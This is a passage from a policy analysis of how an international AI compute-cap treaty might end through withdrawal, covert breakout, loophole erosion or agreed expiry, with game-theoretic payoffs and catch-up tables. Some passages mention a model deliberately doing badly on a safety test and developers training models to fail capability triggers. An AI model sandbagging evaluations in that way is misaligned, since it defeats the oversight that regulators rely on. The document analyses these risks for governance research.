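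The MIRI draft agreement has no end date, but a party may withdraw on 12 months' notice under the usual extraordinary-events clause. During those months, it must help officials certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must also hand over or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. After withdrawing, it still faces the protective actions described under discovered cheating. An earlier version, *Article XV* from If Anyone Builds It, already included the 12-month notice period and the certification.

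Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond earlier treaties. The closest precedent they give for pursuing a state after it has left is the UN's 2006 sanctions on North Korea, which did not stop its weapons programme. They want high barriers to withdrawal because if one country left to race for superintelligence, others might follow. The threat from non-members is a weaker reason for short notice under their plan, because members would deny non-members chips and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

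How much notice compliant states need depends on whether they already have data centres they can use. The table calculates the notice by subtracting Gan's catch-up times, for a follower that is six months behind and becomes free two years into a pause, from two possible restart delays. One delay is six months, and the other is 14 months, for a state that takes two months to decide and 12 to build a gigawatt site.

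| Leaver's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time (months) | Notice needed if restarting takes 6 months | Notice needed if restarting takes 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5.7 | 0.3 | 8.3 |
| 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| 71% | 1.7 | 4.3 | 12.3 |
| 100% (equal compute) | 1.2 | 4.8 | 12.8 |

If a state already has data centres, four months is enough against a rival like today's Chinese developers, whose position is closest to the 27% row, but slightly too short against a stronger rival. A state that must first build data centres needs most of a year or more. These figures assume that the cap stops binding all parties on the same day and that the leaver obeys it until then.

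### Would long notice push a leaver into secrecy?

A state that gives the others enough notice to prepare before it withdraws loses its head start. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, complying is worth 2.5 to a country, while an open withdrawal with that much notice leads to a race, worth 1.0. A secret breakout is also worth 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time, but 3.2 if they don't. A government that has decided to abandon the cap therefore does at least as well by cheating, unless the treaty penalises cheaters more than states that withdraw openly.

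The size of that penalty depends on how likely inspectors are to detect cheating in time. If the chance is 50%, a caught cheater would have to lose an extra 2.2, more than twice the value of the race, for leaving openly to be as attractive as cheating. If it is 90%, an extra loss of about 0.24 would be enough.

Shortening the notice period makes open withdrawal more attractive, but it can make it too attractive. If the period is so short that the others will probably respond too late, a state that leaves can hope for a payoff of 3.2 without cheating. On these payoffs, leaving beats complying once the chance of a late response passes about 68%, and states then have a reason to withdraw lawfully.

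Finke's concern about sovereignty supports the same conclusion. A government's view of AI may change quickly, and a government with no acceptable way out of the treaty is more likely to break its rules. Finke thinks this could happen easily where no party can switch off another's chips, because little besides reputation holds governments to their promises.

This objection applies especially to the MIRI terms. A state that wanted to race would gain nothing by withdrawing if it had to give up its chips, so it would break the agreement instead, openly or in secret. The United States would have to give up most of the world's AI clusters to leave, which no American government is likely to do. Lawful withdrawal would appeal mainly to states with few chips that were tired of inspections.

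The strict terms would still warn the other states, because a state that announced its exit and then refused to surrender its chips would reveal its intentions before inspectors had left its data centres. The warning would be most useful if the treaty set a schedule for surrendering chips, with the first clusters due in the first month or two. MIRI accepts, in a post about countries outside the agreement, that such a warning might not save the cap. If one state rushed to build superintelligence and the others doubted they could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and do the same.

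### Chips held as security

Governments could also discourage withdrawal by giving other parties power over the leaver's chips. Scher and colleagues list three ways to do this, though their draft includes none of them. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Manufacturers could build new chips with locks that need regular approval from several parties, who would withhold it from a state that left. Or the parties could place important data centres in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy the hardware after a withdrawal.

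At first, the locks would cover only a small part of the world's chips. But if the stock kept doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, chips made after the rule took effect would be about 94% of the total after two years. Data centres abroad would not require new hardware, but both sides would have to trust the host, because a host that kept the chips would immediately become a serious competitor.

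According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the AI Futures Project's Plan A uses the same idea by placing or designing large data centres so that a state leaving the deal could not keep a decisive advantage in compute. If the deal collapsed, the parties could disable or destroy the relevant chips, which Buteau calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The licensed data centres in *Introducing Plan A* are a milder safeguard, because the other side's auditors can report a violation but cannot take the chips away.

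Losing chips could slow a withdrawing state as much as a long notice period would. Under the constant-speed formula used earlier, a follower left with a quarter of its chips needs 16 to 24 months, instead of 12, to catch a stopped leader. Seizure also works against a state that gives no notice, if the other side acts before that state can move or unlock its hardware.

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of Plan A, points out that the threat could be used for other purposes. After such a deal, either country could cripple the other's economy, though its own would be crippled in return. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain by destroying everyone's chips. A government might therefore refuse to sign, or keep more of its chips at home, where they would be useful in a race. Limiting the hostage chips to those that few businesses rely on would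 reduce the danger, but a country that wanted to leave the deal could also give up those chips more easily.

### Which developers start ahead

If compliant states are slow to decide how to respond, the withdrawing state's own laboratories start ahead. They have a site, a finished plan and a known date, while their rivals are waiting to learn whether their governments will let them train. The advantage is largest for a developer whose government told it about the withdrawal in advance. A private company in the same country might learn of it only when it is announced, so the order of developers could change even within the withdrawing state.

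If the notice period is longer than the restart delay, the developer already in the lead keeps most of its advantage. Four months' notice would give some companies time to gather more chips. SpaceX, for example, could give Anthropic 90 days' notice on the day of the announcement and get back the chips it rents to Anthropic about a month before the four months ended. Other leases run for years, so a developer that had leased out its chips on those terms would not gain from the same warning.

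Notice protects rivals less when the leading state withdraws. They can prepare, but they remain behind and have fewer chips. In Gan's example of two equal countries, a compliant state two years into a pause has under four months before its rival's lead becomes decisive. A state that was already ahead would reach that point sooner.

Developers outside the treaty can be the only ones training at full speed when a withdrawal takes effect, because the cap never bound them and they don't have to wait out the notice period. MIRI warns that they could also attract researchers whose work the treaty had made illegal. Few of these outsiders could take advantage of this quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. MIRI adds that the outsiders' chips would wear out or become obsolete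 if members refused to sell them new ones. An outsider that had obtained chips anyway, and had spent several years of the cap improving its methods, would start much closer to the leading developers.

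## Gradual erosion through loopholes

A compute cap erodes when developers become able to build what its drafters wanted to prevent, without clearly breaking it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives two conditions for a training limit to work. Dangerous models must need clusters large enough for inspectors to monitor, and models trained below the limit must be safe. Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI draft, thinks several developments could undermine one or both conditions.

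Erosion has no obvious start date, so compliant states cannot measure how long they took to detect it. If every developer uses the same loophole, no state pauses while another advances, but if only some can use it, the others fall behind for as long as they stay within the cap.

### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If that continues, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years after signing would match a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is 27 times as large. At a sixfold rate, it would match a run of about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 216 times as large.

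Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give the sixfold rate as their central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share a training method but differ in size, to estimate how much extra compute improves capability. They credited better algorithms with the progress at the frontier that extra compute could not explain. The estimated yearly gains from better algorithms are fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, depending on the family, and with statistical error they range from no gain to fiftyfold.

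Other estimates are no more precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Tadepalli reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. The estimates are also not all independent, since Anson Ho led both the 2025 study and the 2024 study behind the threefold rate.

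| Yearly efficiency gain | Source of the figure | What a 10^24 FLOP run matches after three years, in today's FLOP | Years until it matches 10^26 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 8 × 10^24 | 6.6 |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 |
| 60× | High end, Barnett | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.1 |

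On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year while training runs were growing. They estimate that at fixed compute, better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about one unit. If research continued as before, a cap that stopped training runs from growing would therefore lengthen the time needed for a step of that size from about two years to three and a half.

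Algorithmic progress might not continue as before under a cap. Developers who cannot train larger models have more reason to look for efficiency. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip restrictions had this effect on DeepSeek, which competed through better memory management and synthetic data. However, large runs may benefit more from new methods than small ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an estimated 22,000-fold gain over a decade with a gain of perhaps 20-fold for models trained with only 10^16 FLOP. If the same pattern holds at larger scales, a cap would erode more slowly than the table suggests. But 10^16 FLOP is a hundred million times smaller than the MIRI limit, so the finding is weak evidence about runs near the cap.

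Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at once. A cap could therefore seem effective for several years and then fail within months.

One remedy is to lower the limit as methods improve. To hold capability steady for three years, the parties would have to cut the limit from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22 at the threefold rate, or to 4.6 × 10^21 at the sixfold rate. The sixfold figure is below the level at which the MIRI draft starts to require reports and inspections. Enforcement would also get harder. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s now needs two years to reach the limit. After three years of progress, it could reach the same capability in 27 days at the threefold rate, or in three and a half days at the sixfold rate.

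Lowering the limit also requires consent. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change lasts only 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. Either government could therefore prolong erosion that benefits its developers by refusing to approve a lower limit.

AI systems could speed up the erosion by doing research themselves. Tadepalli models AI progress with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips. In that model, progress accelerates without limit only if AI systems take over research tasks quickly enough and also become efficient enough to run. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, and the rate of efficiency gains is the largest source of uncertainty. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a cap would make worse, so the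 49% does not apply directly under a cap. Still, the result suggests that a steady threefold rate could be too optimistic if a treaty lets developers use their existing models for research.

### Compute that the limit does not count

Any limit on training needs a rule for what counts as training. The MIRI draft counts any process that adjusts a model's weights, but not prompting a finished model more cleverly or running it for longer on each problem. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, show how much that extra running time can matter. Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and that a forecast made just before they arrived would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

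Reasoning models rely on further training after the main run and on heavy use of compute when they run, but the draft restricts only the training. Its ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training matters because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many are public. The ceiling applies to each run, so an annex would need to explain how to count several runs on the same model.

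Barnett thinks governments may have to monitor how developers run models if running them for longer makes them dangerous. Monitoring would be easier if these long runs needed many chips, because those chips would already be in monitored data centres. But Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research.

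A limit on the final training run also misses compute spent preparing for it, such as the compute a large model uses when a developer distils it into a smaller one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because the compute of the final run is a poor guide to how such a model got its abilities. Inspectors relying on FLOP totals would have the same difficulty.

### Exemptions and lenient regulators

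The MIRI draft lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe. Exempted training runs may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Either the United States or China can veto an exemption, which should prevent the most careless ones. But if each government has a company that wants an exemption, the two could trade approvals. Each exemption would set a precedent for the next applicant, even if it was reasonable by itself.

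Regulators can also weaken a cap by enforcing it selectively. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national regulators with the power to stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies, and assumes that politicians won't interfere with them. A red-team analysis of how the plan could fail in China considers this unrealistic. In its scenario, a Chinese regulator enforces the rules at first but comes under pressure from the central government, local officials and companies. It overlooks an under-reported training run, then a safety test on which a model deliberately did badly. After enough small concessions, a developer is close to building a forbidden system, and the regulator either doesn't know or is helping to hide it.

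The scenario is invented, but the analysis supports it with examples from other industries. Under China's clean-air plan of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and switching off monitors. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspectors. According to the analysis, cities that see an AI company as a source of growth and prestige would probably behave similarly. It recommends giving up on independent regulators in China and relying on technical competence and outside inspection, as in the country's civil nuclear industry, which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects.

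American regulators could also become less strict. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against a cap, as they already do against regulation, and to gain influence as they grow. The MIRI draft limits the damage from weak national enforcement by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP. Smaller runs, and most decisions about what counts as forbidden research, would depend more on national agencies. Chatham House warns that when countries act separately, people tend to evade controls through the gaps between their rules.

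### States outside the agreement

A state that never signed can legally do whatever the cap forbids. According to MIRI, if members deny such a state chips, it would need many years of research into better algorithms to offset the members' advantage in compute. Its companies could weaken the cap sooner by undercutting companies in member states, since they would have no compliance costs. The companies in member states would then lobby their own governments to leave or to relax the rules. MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-members.

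Members might also move forbidden work abroad. The MIRI draft therefore prohibits members, and the people and companies under their jurisdiction, from funding, supervising, teaching or supplying banned research anywhere. Without such a rule, an American or Chinese company could obey the law at home while a foreign subsidiary developed better methods. Every member could use this loophole in theory, but it would favour companies with foreign offices and governments that asked few questions.

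### Why compliant states respond late

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling, an American economist and nuclear strategist, called this problem "salami tactics", because the other side takes what it wants one thin slice at a time. His example is a child told by a parent not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and at each point he is hardly more in the water than before. Soon the parent is asking him not to swim out of sight. Threats work poorly against this because no single step is serious enough to justify carrying them out.

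Erosion of a compute cap would look similar. A government would not restart a dangerous race over a method that cuts training compute by 10%. But at the threefold rate, developers would make gains of that size about once a month. Governments would also disagree about whether anything improper had happened, since publishing a better method or approving a medical exemption might be legal.

A government's own companies may profit from the same loophole. If American developers sell better models each year under a fixed limit, their government would give up tax revenue, and perhaps a lead over China, by tightening the limit. It may prefer to complain about Chinese exemptions and keep its own. Over time, more businesses would depend on the improving models, which would make a tighter limit more expensive.

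Governments can leave even a measurable treaty breach unanswered for years. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, but Italy's *Gorizia*, which entered service in 1931, was more than a tenth over the limit. In 1936 damage forced the ship into the British dockyard at Gibraltar, where British officials could establish that it was too heavy, but Britain did not press the matter. The treaty expired at the end of that year because Japan had given notice in 1934. By then the *Gorizia* had exceeded the limit for about five years without consequences. The ship broke the treaty outright, so compliant states had a stronger case for responding than they would against a state that used a loophole.

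Schelling thought that a country could discourage salami tactics by sometimes reacting when it didn't need to, so that its rivals could not be sure which small step was safe. A government could apply this to a cap by occasionally challenging a minor exemption or an unclear training report. It would lose some goodwill, and if it did this too often, its rivals might decide that the cap was not worth keeping.

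### What could trigger a response

Governments would find it easier to act if they agreed in the treaty on what should trigger action. A FLOP limit is clear, but as algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces more capable models. Measured capability is closer to what governments care about. The MIRI draft provides for tests of models from permitted runs, but no particular result obliges anyone to lower the limit. A stricter treaty could include a set of tests that, at signing, only models trained above the limit could pass. If a permitted model later passed them, the limit would fall automatically.

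Such a trigger has several weaknesses. The model that sets it off already exists, and its developer may have copied the weights. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests. New tests often stop being useful within months because models master them. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that nobody knows which capability would mark a point of no return. Barnett therefore recommends acting early instead of waiting for a clear signal.

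Statistical monitoring of many tests would be harder to fool than any single test. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their scale usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. However, it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, when none had occurred. A government that disliked the result could reasonably call it a false alarm, so such monitoring would be more useful for starting an investigation than for lowering a limit automatically.

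The parties could avoid the measurement problem by agreeing on a schedule, for example cutting the cap threefold every year unless both the United States and China voted to skip the cut. A veto by either country would then ensure the cut happened, rather than leave a loophole open. The cap would become too strict if algorithms improved less than threefold a year and too lenient if they improved more. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP would fall to 10^22 in a little over four years, so the parties would need to be able to monitor much smaller clusters by then.

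### Who can evade a research ban

The MIRI draft would restrict research to stop erosion at its source. The technical body would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "banned" research, which they would have to prevent. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold back AI progress for more than a few months.

Even a leaky ban would help. If it halved the pace of progress, a threefold gain would take two years instead of one. After three years, a run at the limit would then match about 5 × 10^24 of today's FLOP instead of 2.7 × 10^25, and runs at the limit would not match 10^26 for more than eight years.

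Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Governments could interview many of these people, track where they work and place auditors in the organisations most likely to break the rules. Governments would probably notice large programmes with many staff and chips. The ban would be much harder to enforce against a few researchers with ordinary computers, particularly if they were exploring alternatives to today's methods.

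Secret discoveries would be less useful under the rule that allows only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP, because a developer could not test them openly at scale. This would be a serious obstacle if many improvements show their value only in large runs, as the small-scale measurements suggest. A researcher could still test ideas in smaller runs without approval and save the results until the cap ended.

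States have the best chance of evading the ban, because they can put researchers in classified programmes and refuse access by citing national security. Barnett points out that even an innocent state would struggle to prove it had no such programme. Recruiting famous researchers would attract attention, so a government would do better to hire people who were not yet well known. Under the MIRI draft, this would be cheating rather than erosion, but if nobody discovered it, other states would see only that the country's developers had become surprisingly efficient.

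AI systems that can do research are a further problem, because interviews and employment records would not reveal what they are working on. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. By October 2026, according to Tadepalli, AI companies were reporting that AI had sped up their research. Developers with the strongest pre-treaty models would be best placed to use them to speed up research.

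### Which developers start ahead

If every developer can use the loopholes and the gains come mainly from better algorithms, erosion favours the laboratories with the best researchers. Many companies could afford a run of 10^24 FLOP, so how well they used it would matter more than how many chips they owned. Chinese developers have a good supply of researchers and would be at less of a disadvantage than in an unrestricted race. The advantage of having the best researchers would be limited, however, because developers with more chips could still run more experiments and many of the best laboratories' discoveries would spread to their competitors.

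Erosion through heavy use of compute to run models has the opposite effect. The cap doesn't cover that compute, so developers with large data centres could get more from the same model than their rivals. Most of those data centres are American.

If only some developers can use a loophole, leniency can matter more than chips or talent. Suppose one country enforces a research ban while another lets its developers keep improving their algorithms at the threefold rate, and none of their methods leak. After two and a half years, the lenient country's developers would get about as much from a training run as their rivals would from one 16 times larger. At the sixfold rate, that would take about a year and a half. For comparison, ChinaTalk estimates that top American developers have 16 times as much compute as top Chinese ones. These figures are an upper estimate of the advantage from leniency,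 because one country's researchers would probably not match the pace of the whole field, and some of their methods would leak.

American leniency would add to the advantage that American developers already have in chips, so China would have no equivalent advantage to rely on. In both cases, if the cap were later abolished, the favoured developers could immediately use their better methods in much larger runs. Their rivals could copy published methods quickly but would need longer to discover the secret ones.

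## Expiry by mutual agreement

The parties to a compute cap may let a fixed term run out, or they may jointly decide that the cap is no longer needed, for example because researchers have found reliable ways to control more capable models. Either way, every developer becomes free to exceed the cap on the same known day. No government has to detect or prove a breach, and nobody trains larger models while another party is still held back. Exposure is therefore zero, provided the parties set the date far enough ahead for everyone to prepare. A government that needs six months to get ready can refuse any early end date that is less than six months away.

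Developers released from the cap on the same day can still be in very different positions, depending on the chips, electricity supply and staff the treaty let them accumulate, and perhaps on whether it let them finish designing their first large training run.

### Fixed terms

Many treaties have a fixed term, and everyone can tell when it has ended. But Finke rates time limits poorly for accuracy, because a date chosen at signing is a poor guide to whether AI has become safe to develop. Finke's five-year proposal tries to correct this with relaxation conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and disruption to society. The parties must accept these conditions, since an organisation acting alone might set them too loosely for some governments and too strictly for others. If the parties don't agree on conditions, they can extend the cap by two years or let it end.

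An extension needs agreement, so a government that wants the cap to end can decline to renew it, without withdrawing or claiming that extraordinary events have occurred. The ending is mutual only in the sense that everyone accepted the date at the start. Developers would know the possible end date years ahead, but not whether the cap would end then. Finke expects those who are confident that the cap will not be renewed to use the remaining time to prepare for larger runs, and thinks the limits might need amending to cover such preparation.

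New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Both governments had known the date since 2021, when they extended the treaty by five years. Russia closed its sites to American inspectors in 2022, which left each government knowing less about the other's forces. Russia suspended its participation the next year but said it would keep to the numerical limits, according to TASS's *End of Russia-US nuclear accords* (2026). In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the main limits for one more year. Trump never formally replied, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. He said he wanted a better deal that included China, which refused to negotiate. "If it expires, it expires," he said in January, according to Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race*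 (2026). The day before the treaty expired, Russia said both sides were free to choose their next steps. Experts expected that each side could deploy hundreds of warheads above the old limit of 1,550 within a couple of years.

How long a term should be depends partly on what happens after it. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if two countries race at full speed. A joint pause with continued safety research lowers it to 27% if the pause lasts 12 months, 7% if it lasts 24, 2.3% if it lasts 36 and 1.5% if it lasts 48, so the fourth year reduces the chance by less than one percentage point. These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone when the first country reaches the top of Gan's capability scale. If the danger lasts until both countries reach the top, the chance is still 79% after a 24-month pause, because the follower's programme remains dangerous after the leader's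 has succeeded.

### Plan A's pause and restart

Plan A caps capability instead of compute. According to Gan's summary, the United States and China make the deal in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Before the pause, both countries raise the cap at the same time and rate. *Introducing Plan A* says that existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the models, in monitored data centres. During the pause, the expert-level systems work on alignment.

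The restart date is not firm. *Introducing Plan A* says the scenario restarts in 2040 partly to keep the story moving, and that if trustworthy AI systems said they needed until 2100, they should have it. Rodriguez and Cox likewise report that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Because the parties would be waiting for a result, a developer could not plan its first large run around 2040 as it could around the last day of a five-year term.

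The critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that the plan has no decision procedures. If one government thought alignment was solved and the other did not, they could easily disagree about when to restart. The agreement might also fail before then. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. A deal signed in 2029 would have to last eleven years.

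A capability ceiling also changes who is ahead at the restart. If both countries stop all work on stronger models, the gap between them stays the same. Under Plan A, the leaders wait at the ceiling while others study their published research and work towards it. In Gan's main example, a follower needs 12 months to catch a stopped leader, so five years should be more than enough. Kokotajlo, the project's leader, expects several companies in several countries to reach the paused level, according to Rodriguez and Cox. If their models were similar, their order after the restart would depend mostly on chips.

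### Late cheating against a known end date

An agreed end date limits what a cheater can gain, even if inspectors never detect the cheating. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, a follower that breaks out in month 31.8 needs 4.2 months to catch up, exactly the time remaining. If it starts any later, the leader resumes on schedule before the follower catches up.

Shorter pauses give longer protection because the follower has had less time to add chips. By interpolation from Gan's figures, a 24-month pause would be safe from overtaking for roughly its last seven and a half months, and a pause shorter than 12 months would be safe throughout. The safe period is shorter when the follower is stronger. By month 24, a follower whose own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed needs only 3.55 months to overtake, so in a 36-month pause it could still start in month 32 and overtake if nobody caught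 it.

A trailing developer can also gain by cheating late in the cap, even if it doesn't overtake the leader. Under the constant-speed formula used earlier, three months of secret work would close about 41% of the gap. The leader would still be ahead when the cap ended, but by less than it expected.

### How a follower can start behind and move faster

After the release, a developer's speed depends on its model and on the compute it gives to research. In Gan's model,

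speed = research productivity × (research compute)^ε,

where ε, the research elasticity, is one half. This is the square-root rule used earlier, by which four times the compute doubles the pace. Gan assumes the value and does not estimate it from data.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when the cap ends, measured at its restart speed. The table applies Gan's rule to followers that built up more chips during the cap. The last column also includes diffusion, which closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month, the rate inferred earlier from Gan's example.

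| Follower's research compute, relative to the leader's | Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Months to draw level through its own research | Months if it also learns from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | Never | Never, though the gap shrinks |
| 1.5 times | 122% | 27 | 11 |
| 2 times | 141% | 14.5 | 8.1 |
| 4 times | 200% | 6 | 4.4 |
| 9 times | 300% | 3 | 2.5 |

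The follower would need somewhat more chips than this, because the leader's better model helps with research. Gan assumes that research productivity rises tenfold from the bottom of the capability scale to the top. At the gap in the main example, about 6% of the scale, the leader would do research 14% faster than the follower with the same number of chips. The follower would need about 1.3 times as many chips just to match that pace through its own research. If the gap were half the scale, the follower would need ten times as many.

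Chips could also matter more than Gan assumes. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. That implies an elasticity of about 0.7, so four times the compute would make it 2.6 times faster instead of twice as fast.

### Chip stocks

A treaty's rules on chip production largely determine how many chips each country has when it expires. Under Plan A, according to Forethought, the United States has 80% of the world's compute before the deal, China 8% and other countries 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%. The table compares this outcome with keeping stocks in their original proportions and with giving the United States and China equal stocks. It assumes that the two countries have equally good models and use the same share of their compute for research.

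| Rule on chip stocks | China's research speed relative to America's, elasticity 0.5 | The same, elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the shares before the deal | 32% | 20% |
| Plan A's shares in 2040 | 76% | 68% |
| Equal stocks | 100% | 100% |

Forethought worries that Plan A would leave China much better placed if racing resumed, and would like variants that preserve more of the current balance. It leans towards banning new chips and chip factories at first and letting AI improve through software. That would keep America's chip advantage, but China would have less reason to sign.

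Matching the stocks would make the cap more likely to survive until its end date in one way and less likely in another. In Gan's game, a country that expects a smaller share of strategic control gains less from cooperating. If the leader expected 60% of control instead of half, the agreement would hold only until month 2.9, not month 18.9. A promise of more chips might therefore reassure the follower. But a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months after a secret breakout. No agreement could then begin at Gan's baseline inspection cost, though one could if inspections cost half as much. The parties might partly avoid this problem by delivering the follower's extra chips only shortly before the release.

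An agreed end would also leave China better placed than a collapse would. If Plan A broke down and the two countries destroyed their newer data centres as planned, they would fall back on "cold storage", reserves of chips that keep the ratio between the two countries the same as before the deal. By Forethought's figures, China would then have about a tenth of America's compute, compared with more than half after an orderly restart. A collapse would strengthen the United States relative to China, but at an enormous economic cost.

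### Raising the limit in stages

If the parties raise the FLOP limit gradually, a large chip fleet is less of an advantage at first. The table uses the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, and is based on the optimistic assumption that large clusters work as efficiently as small ones.

| New limit (FLOP) | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 12 days | 1 day | 3 hours |
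| 10^26 | 4 months | 12 days | 1 day |
| 10^27 | 3 years | 4 months | 12 days |

At a limit of 10^25 operations, a developer with a million chips finishes its training run less than two weeks before one with 10,000. At 10^27, it finishes about three years sooner. As the limit rises, the advantage would therefore shift from developers with good methods to those with the most chips. Developers with more chips would have some advantage throughout, because they could run more experiments between permitted runs.

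Lifting the cap in stages becomes more valuable the longer chips accumulate. Forethought says compute in Plan A grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If every restriction were then lifted at once, the AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion would run about 600 times faster than without the deal, so one that would have taken a year could be over in a day. With Gan's elasticity, it would run 100 times faster and still take less than four days. A developer that began a week late might never catch up.

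Governments could also relax a limit on capability in stages. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests one option, which is to cap the capability of the models that American companies may use to automate AI research. The cap could rise over time. It would hold back the developers with the best models, however many chips they owned.

The parties could also let everyone do the same preparatory work before each increase. If the treaty forbade planning for larger runs until the last day, developers with experienced staff would probably be ready first. If it allowed planning and hardware tests during, for example, the last six months, every developer with a suitable data centre could start at about the same time. A developer without one would gain little, because it would not have enough chips to run its finished design.

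### A joint project instead of a race

The parties could lift the cap only for a joint AI project and keep every other developer under the limit. Finke sees this as a way to let partners spend more on safety without fearing that a competitor will overtake them. The project would also require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful relative to any one member state. If the cap could end only once a particular country had joined, that country could keep everyone else under the limit by refusing to join.

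A state that expected to be behind after an open release would have the most reason to prefer a joint project. Under Gan's illustrative payoffs, a leader might accept one too. If two countries shared control and the development cost of 0.8 equally, and the project carried the 20% risk of catastrophe that Gan assigns to one country advancing alone, each country would get 0.8 × 3 − 0.4 = 2.0. A country would do better in a race only if it expected to get more than about 92% of control. If the joint project were as dangerous as a race, that threshold would fall to 67%. A government confident of winning might still not want to share control.

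Kokotajlo prefers many developers to a single project. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he says a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible and that he wants other companies and countries to catch up. In a joint project, members would compete over who staffs, hosts and directs it instead of competing as separate developers. If they later fell out, countries whose researchers had worked on the newest models would start ahead.

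### Which developers start ahead

If every limit ends on the same day, the owners of the most chips start ahead. They would mostly be established AI companies and cloud providers, which can keep buying chips to serve customers under a cap that restricts only training.

New entrants would find it easier to compete if research had been public. According to *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, full research transparency would essentially let a newcomer turn money into compute and compute into frontier models. It would still have to train its own model, because Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose "everything but the model weights" (Axios, *First look*, 2026). A newcomer would have fewer chips than the established companies, so it would have a better chance if the limit rose in stages. It could then raise money and build data centres while the early limits kept companies with more chips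 from pulling far ahead.

Pooling could also put a Chinese project in the lead after an orderly release. With Plan A's 2040 compute shares, a project using two-thirds of China's chips would have about 13% of the world's compute. Three American companies dividing their country's chips equally would have just under 12% each.

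## The four endings compared from the same starting position

The earlier examples used different rivals and delays for each ending, so this worked example gives all four the same start. The leader is six months ahead, and the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. A compliant state needs three months to decide on a response and restart. Speeds are constant, so growing chip stocks do not shorten the catch-up time.

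This example was invented for the comparison. The six- and 12-month figures come from Gan's main example, but no source estimates the detection dates, the restart delay or the size of the loophole.

### If the follower breaks the cap

The table combines the exposure test with the constant-speed formula for catch-up. In the erosion case, the follower uses a loophole to do its own research at 40% of normal speed, but the leader's developers don't.

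| How the cap ends | Exposure (months) | Catch-up time (months) | Share of the gap left when the leader restarts | Who is ahead at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size cheating, found after 7 months | 10 | 12 | 8% | The leader's established developers, barely |
| Full-size cheating, found after 12 months | 15 | 12 | None | The follower's covert project |
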